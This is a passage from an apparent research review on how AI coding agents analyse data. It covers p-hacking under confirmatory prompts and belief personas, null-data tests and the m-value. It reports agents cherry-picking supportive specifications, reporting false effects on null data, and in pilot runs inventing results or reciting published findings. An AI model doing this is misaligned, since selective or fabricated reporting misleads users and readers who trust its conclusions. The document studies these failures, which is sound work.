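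They conclude that Codex matches the diversity of human teams and that Claude Code exceeds it. Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications and roughly matched them in the spread of results, but its specifications were much more alike than theirs. It used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. Claude Code ran about three times as many specifications as either Codex or the human teams, but two of its specifications typically differed no more than two from the human teams. Half of its runs used the same 13 countries as Brady and Finnigan, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

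The agents did not simply copy human analyses. No agent specification matched a human one on all 174 choices. Claude Code usually included both the stock and the flow of immigration in its main model, which none of the 20 human teams did.

This variety makes selection easy. In its neutral plans, Claude Code proposed about 20 specifications on average, but it ran 53. About 19% of the estimates were significant in the hypothesized direction, so a typical run had around ten results that seemed to support the hypothesis, even without a request for them. The agent could reach the requested verdict by giving those ten results more weight than the other 43, without altering any regression.

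### Biased estimates and biased verdicts

Asher and colleagues found bias in the estimates, and Alizadeh and colleagues found it in the verdicts. The two experiments measured different things, so the same behavior could produce both results. Suppose an agent runs 50 specifications and picks the most favorable one. If it reports only that estimate, the reported effect is too large. If it also submits all 50, their distribution looks ordinary, and the bias appears only in the verdict.

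An agent can also bias its estimates before selecting among them, by shifting its whole set of specifications towards the desired result. This may account for some of Claude Code's small increase from 18.7% to 26.0%. If the agent instead reports results selectively, a reviewer who checks each regression might find nothing wrong, even though the conclusion ignores most of the results. Comparing the conclusion with the full table would reveal the selection, but only if the agent kept every estimate.

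Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results to interpret, leaving it no opportunity to search. Four sets of instructions told the model to be neutral, honest, extremely critical or determined to find evidence of significance. The summaries described a clear effect, an apparent effect that a robustness check had ruled out, a null result from a large sample and a null result from a small one. The model responded 30 times to each of the 16 combinations of summary and instructions, and another language model judged whether each response misrepresented the data.

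When told to look for significance in the large-sample null, the model never misstated the result in 30 responses, although its tone was too positive or negative in 27. It had no other specifications to choose from. This fits the idea that Claude Code's verdicts changed so much partly because it had dozens of estimates to choose from, but the models and instructions differed too much to be sure.

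Pressure in the opposite direction had a larger effect. With extremely critical instructions, the model wrongly cast doubt on the clear effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under neutral instructions. It treated features such as the sample size or the consistency of the effect as reasons for suspicion, but did not invent numbers. A user who tries to prevent false positives by demanding harsh criticism may therefore miss true effects. The study used only one summary for each type of data, so the 30 responses show how consistently the model reacted to that summary, not how often it would react this way to other summaries.

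### Doing what the user asked

Claude Code was following instructions when it selected results that supported the hypothesis. A user who asks for the most favorable results knows that they are a selection, but people who read the conclusion without seeing the prompt may not. If the agent writes only that the data support the hypothesis, without disclosing that it selected the results on request, these readers won't know to discount the conclusion and the report will mislead them.

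When an agent reports a false discovery unprompted, the first person it misleads is the user. Someone who asked Liu's agents a neutral question about returns had no reason to expect so many false signals. The user had made no special request that the agents could disclose or refuse, and may have wanted an honest answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues caution against interpreting Claude Code's response as deliberate deception, since it could also reflect instruction-following or the way the agent handles ambiguous evidence. They describe the confirmatory condition in one place as an instruction to select supportive results and in another as an instruction to audit the published null. A conclusion that ignores most of the estimates is closer to what the user ordered under the first description, but an instruction to audit would not excuse it.

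The agents that Asher and colleagues tested refused an open request for significance, but they might still choose a favorable result on their own. In *Inference after coding agents*, Claude refused to pick the most compelling finding, but the paper warns that this does not establish that Claude models resist selecting results based on the data. In the paper's reanalysis of a well-known minimum-wage study, coding agents reported p-values that bunched just below 0.05. Most of the bunching came from searching over specifications, including different measures of employment. The agents' choices also reflected what seemed sensible to them, not only significance.

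Some prompts fall between a neutral question and a request for a result. When Liu mentioned earlier research that had found a signal, the agents reported more signals, although nobody had asked them to. A user can create pressure without intending to, so refusing only obvious requests for p-hacking would not protect that user.

### What a published null leaves uncertain

Published null results are sometimes wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose half of the effects that researchers study exist, and their tests detect 80% of those and give false positives for 5% of the rest. Of every 200 studies, 95 would correctly find no effect and 20 would miss a real one, so about 17% of the null results would be wrong. If the tests detected only 50% of real effects, about 34% of the null results would be wrong.

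A confidence interval helps distinguish an informative null from an uninformative one. In Balani and Panda's large-sample null (120 observations), the 95% interval for the difference between two groups on a similarity score ran from −0.006 to 0.004, which rules out all but tiny differences. In their small-sample null (24 observations), the interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024, which is compatible with no difference or a substantial decrease. When told to look for significance in the small-sample null, the model misrepresented the result in all 30 responses, though mostly by describing it as a clean or credible null. A test that scored every "no effect" answer as correct would have missed this mistake.

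The immigration data are ambiguous too. If there were no effect and all the tests were valid, about 2.5% of estimates should be significant in each direction. In Claude Code's neutral runs, about 19% were significantly negative and 4% significantly positive. This imbalance could come from a small true effect, or from standard errors that are too small combined with similar choices across runs. Among the human teams, 22% of estimates were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive. An excess in both directions suggests that some tests overstated their precision, or that the true relation differs between measures and groups of countries.

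So Claude Code's 10% and Codex's 15% under neutral instructions are not false-positive rates. The agents could also search the web during these runs and might have taken their answers from Brady and Finnigan's paper.

The effect of the confirmatory prompt is easier to interpret because the data stayed the same. Whatever the true effect of immigration, the same data can't justify 10% support under one prompt and 90% under another. But we can't say which individual verdicts were wrong, or how often Claude Code would claim an effect under this prompt if none existed.

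An agent's estimate can also differ from the published one for reasons other than bias. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's paper. With the original code, both agents matched the published estimates. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the published direction and significance level for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but almost none of their estimates matched exactly. The published text left out four data-preparation choices, such as how to treat a code for missing income, and different reasonable guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. To measure the effect of pressure, an experimenter should therefore compare an agent's estimates under pressure with the same agent's estimates from neutral runs.

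An experimenter could also measure the error rate directly by randomly reassigning each country's immigration history to another country, then repeating the confirmatory prompt on many datasets shuffled this way. Bertrand and colleagues did something similar with placebo laws.

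## Agents given opposing beliefs and permuted survey data

An agent whose instructions give it a belief may lean towards one answer even when nobody asks for a particular result. In July 2026, Miao and colleagues published an experiment in which agents with opposing beliefs analyzed the same data. They repeated it on a copy of the immigration survey with shuffled immigration figures, so that the data contained no true effect.

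### One hundred specifications per agent

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare programs? | about 152,000 respondents in the International Social Survey Programme, 1985 to 2016 | for and against immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US adults in a national health survey, 2013 to 2023 | for and against coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | about 51,000 US high school students, 2019 to 2023 | it does harm, or the harm is doubtful |
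| Are gut bacteria related to body mass index? | 5,912 people in the American Gut Project | they are, or the link is doubtful |

Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in total. All used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Claude Code software. Each agent's instructions opened with a persona, a short paragraph describing a scientist with one of the two beliefs. No persona included an instruction to look for a particular conclusion, and all ended with the same request to analyze the data rigorously.

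The immigration personas, however, gave the agent strong views on immigration policy as well as a belief about the evidence. The pro-immigration version added, "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective." The agent also had to recall its perspective at the start of every round of analysis. This put much more emphasis on the opinion than a user would by mentioning it once.

Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. It had to vary the outcome, the exposure measure, the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the controls. Between rounds, it reviewed its results and explained what it would change. At the end, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its headline finding.

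The instructions therefore required a long search, and the experiment can't show whether an agent would have searched that widely on its own. In Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral runs on similar data, Claude Code averaged 53 specifications and Codex about 18.

### Opposing answers on immigration

Miao and colleagues express each estimate as the change in the probability of supporting a welfare program when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average headline estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. Taken literally, this is a 20-percentage-point difference in the estimated change in public support when the immigrant share rises by ten percentage points.

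The gap between human teams that analyzed the same survey was 0.028, and the agents reproduced 72% of it (calculated before rounding). The agents' Z statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed much more than the human teams' did. Since the agents' estimates differed less, this suggests that their standard errors were smaller, either because their models were more precise or because they overstated their precision. According to *Inference after coding agents*, Miao and colleagues give the agents' Z gap as 5.7 in the text, but their plot shows 4.2.

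The human data come from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* by Borjas and Breznau (2026). They asked 158 researchers in 71 teams about their position on immigration policy before the teams analyzed the data. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that the teams estimated 1,253 models and that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams.

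That finding is now in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but traced the association to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. After they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't prove that ideology had no effect on the teams, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and so is any amount calculated as 72% of it.

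The labels for human teams and agents may not match either. Miao and colleagues classify a human team as anti-immigration if it had a strong prior belief that the hypothesis was true, but a researcher can favor immigration and still expect it to reduce support for welfare. The agents' gap also depends on how forcefully the personas are worded, so stronger wording might have produced 100% or 150% of the human gap. The relative size of the two gaps is therefore weak evidence about whether agents and people are biased in the same way.

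### Exploration and selection

A belief can affect which specifications an agent tries (exploration) and which one it reports (selection). To separate the two, Miao and colleagues averaged the ten estimates in each round across the 20 agents with the same belief. Let G₁ and G₁₀ be the gaps between the opposing groups in the first and tenth rounds, and let G_F be the gap between their headline estimates. Then

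G_F = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G_F − G₁₀)

They attribute G₁₀ − G₁ to exploration and G_F − G₁₀ to selection. Suppose the gap is 1 unit in the first round, 4 in the tenth and 10 between the headline estimates. Exploration then accounts for 3 units and selection for 6. The remaining unit, present from the first round, may also come from the belief, because the agents knew their perspective before they fitted any models.

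The division is only approximate, since an agent could choose its headline result from any round. If it tried an extreme specification in round four, dropped that approach and then reported the result anyway, the whole effect would count as selection. For social media and gut bacteria, where the agents disagreed about whether an effect exists, Miao and colleagues used the absolute value of each estimate. On this measure, an agent that tried more subgroups would seem to find stronger effects, because small samples give larger estimates by chance in both directions.

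On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues pooled about 6,000 specifications from the agents given opposing beliefs and from 20 agents with no stated belief, then kept the 4,392 that passed a methodological review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most to the sign. Using the stock of immigrants multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, and using the flow multiplied them by 5.3. If the odds were otherwise even, the chance of a positive estimate would be 10% with the stock and 84% with the flow.

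The agents' choices followed the same pattern. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using the flow and 0.62 times the odds of using the stock. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues recorded, the more strongly pro-immigration agents favored a choice, the more positive its estimates tended to be (rank correlation 0.72).

The specifications run by anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents overlapped substantially, but their headline results often had opposite signs. In the published plot, 12 of 17 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 17 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. Both groups had many positive and many negative estimates to choose from, so the choice of which to report must have contributed considerably to the difference.

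In another version of the experiment, every agent had to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined scale of welfare support. The opposing groups still reported different effects through their choices of sample, controls and model. Registering the outcome in advance would therefore prevent outcome switching here, but not bias from these other choices.

### Shuffled immigration figures

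On the real data, one group of agents might be closer to the truth than the other. To remove any true effect, Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the six immigration measures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. Norwegians interviewed in 2006, for example, might receive Japan's immigration figures from 1996. They left the respondents' attitudes and each country's economic data in place. All other settings stayed the same, with 20 agents per belief and 100 specifications per agent.

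The gap between the opposing groups shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear (p = 1 × 10⁻⁶). Miao and colleagues also found a gap on shuffled data when they used Codex with GPT-5.4, so the result isn't specific to Claude.

These results come from a single shuffled dataset. As with the shuffled doses of painkiller, one shuffle can contain a sizable correlation by chance. Such a correlation can't explain the gap between the groups, because both received the same file and would have found it equally easily. But it can affect the size of the gap, since a file with larger chance correlations gives a biased agent more extreme results to pick from. Estimating the typical gap on null data would require many shuffles.

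The fall from 0.020 to 0.008 suggests that much of the original disagreement depended on patterns in the real data, where choosing the stock or the flow of immigrants as the measure shifts the estimate in a predictable direction. After the shuffle, an agent can't know in advance which measure will favor its belief, so it has to search for a result that does so by chance.

The p-value for the gap is very small because it compares whole groups of agents, so it does not show that individual agents reported significant effects. On the real data, the 95% confidence intervals for individual specifications averaged 0.014 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.0036. If standard errors were similar after the shuffle, a gap of 0.008 would be 2.2 standard errors. If the two groups were also symmetric around zero, they would average −0.004 and +0.004, each only 1.1 standard errors from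 zero, and a typical headline estimate would not be significant.

The gap between the two groups' averages shows that the belief in the agents' instructions affected their choices, because nothing else differed between the groups. It doesn't measure how far either group was from the truth. Averages of −0.004 and +0.004 are 0.008 apart, but so are averages of +0.004 and +0.012, where both groups err in the same direction. The gap is also not a false-positive rate, and it can't predict how often an agent with no stated belief would report an effect.

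The test is also mild because Miao and colleagues shuffled each country and survey year separately. This removes the persistence of immigrant shares over time, so an agent that ignores persistence when computing standard errors would do better on these data than it should.

### Newer models ignore the persona

*Inference after coding agents* repeats the experiment on the real immigration data with the same personas, using the original model and two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

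| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive effect | Average Z, anti minus pro (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 (−5.3 to −3.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none | +0.4 (+0.1 to +0.8) |
| GPT-6 Luna | none | none | +0.2 (0.0 to +0.5) |

The original result holds for the original model, but with the newer models the small remaining gap is in the opposite direction from what the personas' beliefs would predict. Miao and colleagues' finding therefore applies to certain models, not to data-analysis agents in general. The newer models might still respond to a different wording, as Claude Code did to Alizadeh and colleagues' confirmatory prompt.

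The repetition also uncovered a fault in the data file that Miao and colleagues had released. Some respondents were listed under the wrong country, and some outcome columns contained answers to other questions. They probably introduced the fault when preparing the file for release, since Sonnet 4.6 gave results closer to the published ones on corrected data. Assigning people to the wrong country weakens the link between their attitudes and immigration, so the faulty file was accidentally a partly shuffled dataset. The personas still affected the agents' results on this file, with a gap in average Z of −3.8.

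GPT-6 Luna illustrates the difference between a persona gap and a false-positive rate. In a separate experiment in *Inference after coding agents*, it analyzed simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent choose the outcome, follow-up date, sample and regression. GPT-6 Luna reported p < 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. Given the same kind of request, Claude Opus 5.5 reported p < 0.05 on 54% of datasets and GPT-6.1 Sol on 88%.

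Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, so these rates do not apply to neutral questions. But they show that a model can have almost no gap between opposing personas and still report false effects nearly every time. Comparing personas detects only the errors that depend on the belief an agent is given.

### Reviews that saw one analysis at a time

Miao and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could spot the biased analyses. An AI agent first checked each headline analysis and repaired faulty standard errors and other serious mistakes. A reviewer using GPT-5.4, a different model from the one that did the analysis, then passed or failed the repaired version. It passed 86% of analyses across the four questions. On immigration, it passed 34 of 40, 17 from each side.

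Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged ten analyses from each question. Each analysis had three reviewers, and 78% of the 40 passed by majority vote. With so few analyses, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 62% to 88%.

The reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, which makes the 78% hard to interpret. Suppose each reviewer ignored the analysis and passed it at random with probability 0.7. A majority of three would then pass it with probability

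3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.78

The real reviewers surely did better than that, but the pass rate shows only that most analyses contained nothing that two out of three experts would call a serious error. It doesn't show that the experts could reliably tell good analyses from bad ones.

The criterion was also deliberately lenient. An analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach, and under the instructions, choosing a different measure, sample or model did not count as a mistake. Reviewers saw only a summary of the reported specification, not the other 99, so they could not tell whether the agent had picked that specification because it supported the agent's belief.

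In the immigration study, by contrast, Borjas and Breznau found that human referees, who were also participants, gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views for or against immigration. The difference may mean that agents with a persona choose more defensible methods than partisan researchers do. But it may also come from the grading, because the human referees gave scores, while the agents' analyses received a pass-or-fail verdict, which can't distinguish an excellent design from a barely acceptable one.

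### The m-value

Since reviewing one analysis at a time can't reveal selection, Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with results from other reasonable analyses of the same data. Let t₀ be the reported Z statistic, and let T be the Z statistic from an analysis drawn at random from a reference set. The m-value (short for "multiverse value") is

m = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) }

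The m-value is small when few analyses in the reference set give a result at least as extreme in the same direction. It differs from a p-value in that it concerns how the result would vary across analyses of the same dataset, rather than across datasets under the same analysis. If the reported analysis were drawn at random from a large reference set, the m-value would fall below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

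Suppose ten reference analyses give these Z statistics:

−3.1, −2.4, −1.8, −1.2, −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 1.3, 2.2

A researcher reports Z = 2.2, which corresponds to p = 0.028. Only one of the ten values is that high, so the upper tail is 1/10 and m is 0.2. With ten analyses, m can't be below 0.2 for any result in the set. A useful reference set needs hundreds of analyses, and human teams rarely record that many.

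Miao and colleagues have agents generate the reference set, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, this set consists of the 4,392 specifications from the opposing and neutral agents. The 60 runs cost about $100. The middle 95% of the Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, a range that includes both strongly negative and significantly positive effects.

Of 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the human analyses were random draws from the agents' set. The excess was smaller at the 0.01 threshold, with 1.8% of analyses below it compared with an expected 1%. Among statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, which was 2.4 times the share among the agents' significant analyses.

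Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but we would also see it if people analyze data differently from Claude. About 20% of the human analyses used model types that the agents never tried, and the agents had to vary their specifications more widely than a researcher normally would. The formal tests of the excess also treat the 897 analyses as independent observations, although each team contributed about 21 analyses on average and presumably reused many of its choices.

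The agents' reference set may include specifications that overstate their precision. In one example, a human analysis with Z = −12.2 has an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or some 66, gave a result at least that negative. Such a Z statistic is hard to believe when immigration was measured in only 46 countries. These specifications probably treated people in the same country as independent observations, as the conventional tests of placebo laws did with women in the same state. If so, they passed review despite this error, and they make extreme human results look more ordinary than they should.

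The theory behind the m-value also fits null data poorly. Miao and colleagues split the variance of an estimate β̂ into two parts, where D is the dataset and M the analysis:

Var(β̂) = E_M[Var_D(β̂ | M)] + Var_M[E_D(β̂ | M)]

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second, which they say the m-value targets, is the variation among analyses after averaging over datasets. On properly shuffled data, the estimates from every sound analysis average zero over repeated shuffles, so the second term is zero. But the estimates from one shuffled file would still differ by chance, and the m-value would count those differences as disagreement between methods.

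### Choosing the reference agents

The m-value depends on which agents supply the reference set, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. In the small example, an experimenter could add five analyses from agents with an extreme anti-immigration persona, all with Z = −3.5.

| Reported Z | p-value | m with the original ten | m with the five added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.1 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.9 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
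| 2.2 | 0.028 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The strongly negative result now looks ordinary and the positive one more unusual, although neither the data nor the reported analyses have changed. Someone who wanted to defend a negative result could therefore choose personas that make it look ordinary. This would add another undisclosed choice to a method meant to expose such choices.

Miao and colleagues tested part of this problem by rebuilding the reference set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The new m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the old ones, which is reassuring. The two sets also agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses, but this is weaker evidence. Only 13.5% fell below 0.05 originally, so a reference set with no values below 0.05 would have agreed for 86.5%. Both models responded to the personas, so the check doesn't cover models that ignore them.

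In *Inference after coding agents*, GPT-6 Luna received the immigration data from a fictional think tank that favored immigration and wanted a compelling finding for a policy brief. It ran the same regression on all six welfare attitudes, got six negative estimates and reported the clearest, on support for the unemployed (Z = −2.63, p = 0.012). The m-value was based on 60 runs of the same model, 20 each for the original think tank, one that opposed immigration and a nonpartisan team. About 12% of the 811 analyses from these runs were at least as negative as the reported result, which gave an m-value of 0.23.

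By that measure, the finding was unremarkable. But when GPT-6 Luna repeated the task on random subsets of the countries, it chose the same analysis in 15.8% of subsets where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.012 or lower and in only 6.4% of the others, so its choice clearly depended on the result. The m-value did not reflect this because the agents with other personas also tended to find negative effects, and many of them reported the same analysis.

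The reported association may still be real, since it remained significant after a correction for this selection (p = 0.030). But a chance correlation that appeared in most specifications of a null dataset would look just as ordinary, because every agent would find it, whatever its persona, and the m-value would be large.

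## AI analysts compared with human many-analysts studies

Liu's four agents reported a signal in 16 to 44% of the datasets that contained none. Liu tested no people, so these rates don't show whether a human analyst would have done better. Many-analysts studies, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, are a natural source of comparison. In 2026 several groups repeated such studies, or close copies of them, with agents. These groups all used real data, so their results show how much analysts disagree, but not how often they are wrong.

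### Four projects with human teams

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu's *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) and Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) start from the same four human many-analysts projects.

| Project | Teams | Task | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) | 29 | Do soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 20 teams found significant evidence of this, 9 did not |
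| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) | 70 | Nine hypotheses about one set of brain scans | Results varied widely between teams |
| Breznau and colleagues (2022) | 73 | Does immigration reduce support for social policy? | Teams disagreed on the sign of the effect |
| Menkveld and colleagues (2024) | 164 | Six hypotheses about changes in a futures market | The middle half of the estimates spanned about one standard error |

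The last row uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the teams' estimates. Menkveld and colleagues call this kind of spread a nonstandard error. It describes how much estimates vary between analysts working on the same sample, whereas a standard error describes how much the same analyst's estimate would vary from sample to sample.

According to Gao and Xiao, the observable characteristics of the immigration teams explain only 4% of the variation in the teams' results. They attribute the other 96% to undocumented analytical choices. That is plausible, but the unexplained variation could have other sources, including mistakes.

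*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examines how common such disagreement is outside a few famous datasets. It covers 100 published studies, with at least five researchers reanalyzing one claim from each. All the analysts reached the original result in only about one third of cases, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results*, which appears to summarize this project. Unanimity is a demanding standard, however. If five analysts each had an independent 80% chance of matching the original, all five would match only about one third of the time (0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most reanalyses did confirm the original claims, and experiments held up better than observational studies.

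### Whether the teams answered one question

Auspurg and Brüderl argued that the soccer project's teams were partly answering different questions. Suppose that players with darker skin more often play in defense, where fouls are common. A team that compares all players will find that those with darker skin get more red cards, while a team that compares only players in the same position may find no difference. Both could be right, because the first team is describing who gets red cards and the second is asking whether referees treat similar players differently. The 20 to 9 split would then partly reflect different interpretations of the question, as well as disagreement about referees.

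The usual remedy is to fix the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis must estimate. Bertran and colleagues did this for their agents. On the soccer data, every agent had to report the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. Without such a rule, one analyst might report an odds ratio and another a difference in probabilities, and the two numbers would differ even if both had run the same regression.

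The agents' results still varied widely. For a question about television news and political views, the estimates ran from negative to positive, depending on which control variables and regression method the agents used and how they calculated standard errors and combined survey years. This is some evidence that a fixed estimand does not remove disagreement. But it is only a partial answer to Auspurg and Brüderl, because an "adjusted" difference leaves open what to adjust for, which was the difficulty in the example of the defenders.

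Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented specification of one human soccer team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate. For this specification at least, the written description left little room for disagreement.

### Agents told to doubt and agents told to p-hack

The main experiment had 4,946 runs on three datasets: the soccer data, a randomized trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the American election surveys from 1948 to 2020, which were used for the question about television news. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each agent had to conclude whether or not its analysis supported the hypothesis, and an inconclusive result counted as "not supported".

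Bertran and colleagues varied the agent's instructions in five ways. A separate auditor agent then read the complete record of each run and excluded runs with invalid methods.

| Persona | What the instructions added | Runs that the auditor excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on the result | 22% |
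| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the most favorable defensible specification | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but reach the goal by any means and keep it out of the report | 57% |

The share of verdicts that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. The gap on the soccer data was between these. Much of the difference comes from an explicit order to p-hack, because the negative and positive personas differed only modestly. Claude Code behaved similarly in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, where a stated belief changed few verdicts but a request for supportive results changed most of them.

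The largest gap appeared in a randomized trial, which is surprising because the choice of control variables should matter least there. But a small change in an estimate can change the verdict if the estimate is close to the significance threshold. The confirmation-seeking instructions also called for one-sided tests, which halve the p-value of any result in the predicted direction, so p = 0.08 becomes p = 0.04 without any change to the regression. Bertran and colleagues think the gap varied between datasets because the underlying effects differed in strength.

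The experiment needed an auditor because, in pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others recited the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the file. Excluding invalid runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

The auditor's accuracy is harder to judge, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Under the standard instructions, it excluded 5% of Sonnet's runs and 19 to 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best of the four analysts, or the auditor may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

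The soccer data offer the closest comparison with people on the share of positive verdicts, since 20 of 29 human teams (69%) found significant evidence. The human reports that Rewolinski and colleagues scored leaned towards "yes" nearly as often as their agent's answers did, but nobody knows the correct answer.

### Six questions about one investment fund

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents more than 7 billion rows of trading records, covering ten years, for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American stocks. The agents had to estimate yearly changes in six features of the market, including how much people traded and how much prices moved within a day. One hundred agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated container, because some agents had read one another's reports in trial runs without isolation.

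Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports the same experiment as its pilot study, with the same agents, total cost ($1,558) and results. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The question about trading volume produced the widest split. Ninety agents found that volume had grown by about 6.1% a year, and sixty found that it had shrunk by about 4.6% a year. The first group measured volume in dollars and the second in shares. For any day,

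log(dollar volume) = log(share volume) + log(price)

so the two trends differ by the trend in the price, here 10.7 percentage points a year. (Gao and Xiao write that the price roughly doubled over the decade, but a gap of this size implies that it nearly tripled.) Investors traded fewer shares, each worth much more. All 150 agents could be right, although they gave opposite answers to the question of whether volume rose.

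Whether agents measured volume in dollars or shares explains 95% of the variation in their volume estimates. The agents disagreed much less where the instructions defined the quantity precisely. All 150 agents found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed. Their estimates differed mainly because only some of them used logarithms.

After this independent work, each agent revised its report twice, once after receiving written reviews from two AI evaluators and again after seeing the five highest-rated reports.

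| Interquartile range, percentage points a year | Independent work | After peer review | After the top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Peer review had almost no effect on the spread among the agents, although 42% of them changed what they measured after reading the reviews. The agents received different criticisms, so some moved towards the middle of the group while others moved away from it. In Menkveld and colleagues' project, feedback reduced the spread among human teams by 47% over four stages. Gao and Xiao caution against a direct comparison because the market and most of the questions were different.

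Gao and Xiao report in their abstract that the top-rated reports reduced the spread of estimates by 80 to 99% "within converging measure families". That figure covers only the groups of estimates that converged. Across all the agents, the spread fell for three questions, rose for two and stayed the same for one.

The agents mostly copied the top-rated reports they saw. Of the five on volume, two measured it in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure, but the group was no closer to agreement.

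Copying can also change the answer, as it did on the volatility question. At first, the typical agent found that volatility had risen by about 3% a year. Almost no agents had adjusted separately for 2020 and 2022, but 96% did so after reading the top-rated reports. The typical estimate then dropped to about 0.2% a year for agents that used levels and 1.2% for those that used logarithms. High ratings from other AI evaluators do not show that this adjustment is right, because that depends on what the user wants to know. If a highly rated report contained a false positive, agents that copied its method might repeat the error.

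### The choice of model

The spread also depends heavily on which models are used. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change helps predict the next. All the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. Gao and Xiao later ran 35 agents with OpenAI's Codex, and 34 measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume was 1.7 points for these agents and 10.7 for the Claude agents.

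Part of this drop comes from the interquartile range itself, which can miss a second cluster of estimates if it contains less than a quarter of the analysts. If 26% of analysts report −4.6 and the rest report +6.1, the range is 10.7. If only 24% report −4.6, it falls to almost zero. The Sonnet agents split evenly on volume, but 80% of the 50 Opus agents chose dollars. A researcher who ran only Opus would have seen nearly unanimous results for volume and could easily have missed that the question had two answers.

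### GPT-5.2 on the human teams' own data

*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, between 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the 164 human teams in Menkveld and colleagues' project. The runs used the project's original market data and tested all six of its hypotheses. Because the data are confidential, GPT-5.2 was given only a description of the file. It wrote the analysis code, a local computer ran it, and GPT-5.2 revised the code if it failed or left results missing.

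| Change per year, % | Median, people | Median, GPT-5.2 | Middle 50%, people | Middle 50%, GPT-5.2 | Middle 80%, people | Middle 80%, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realized spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realized spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
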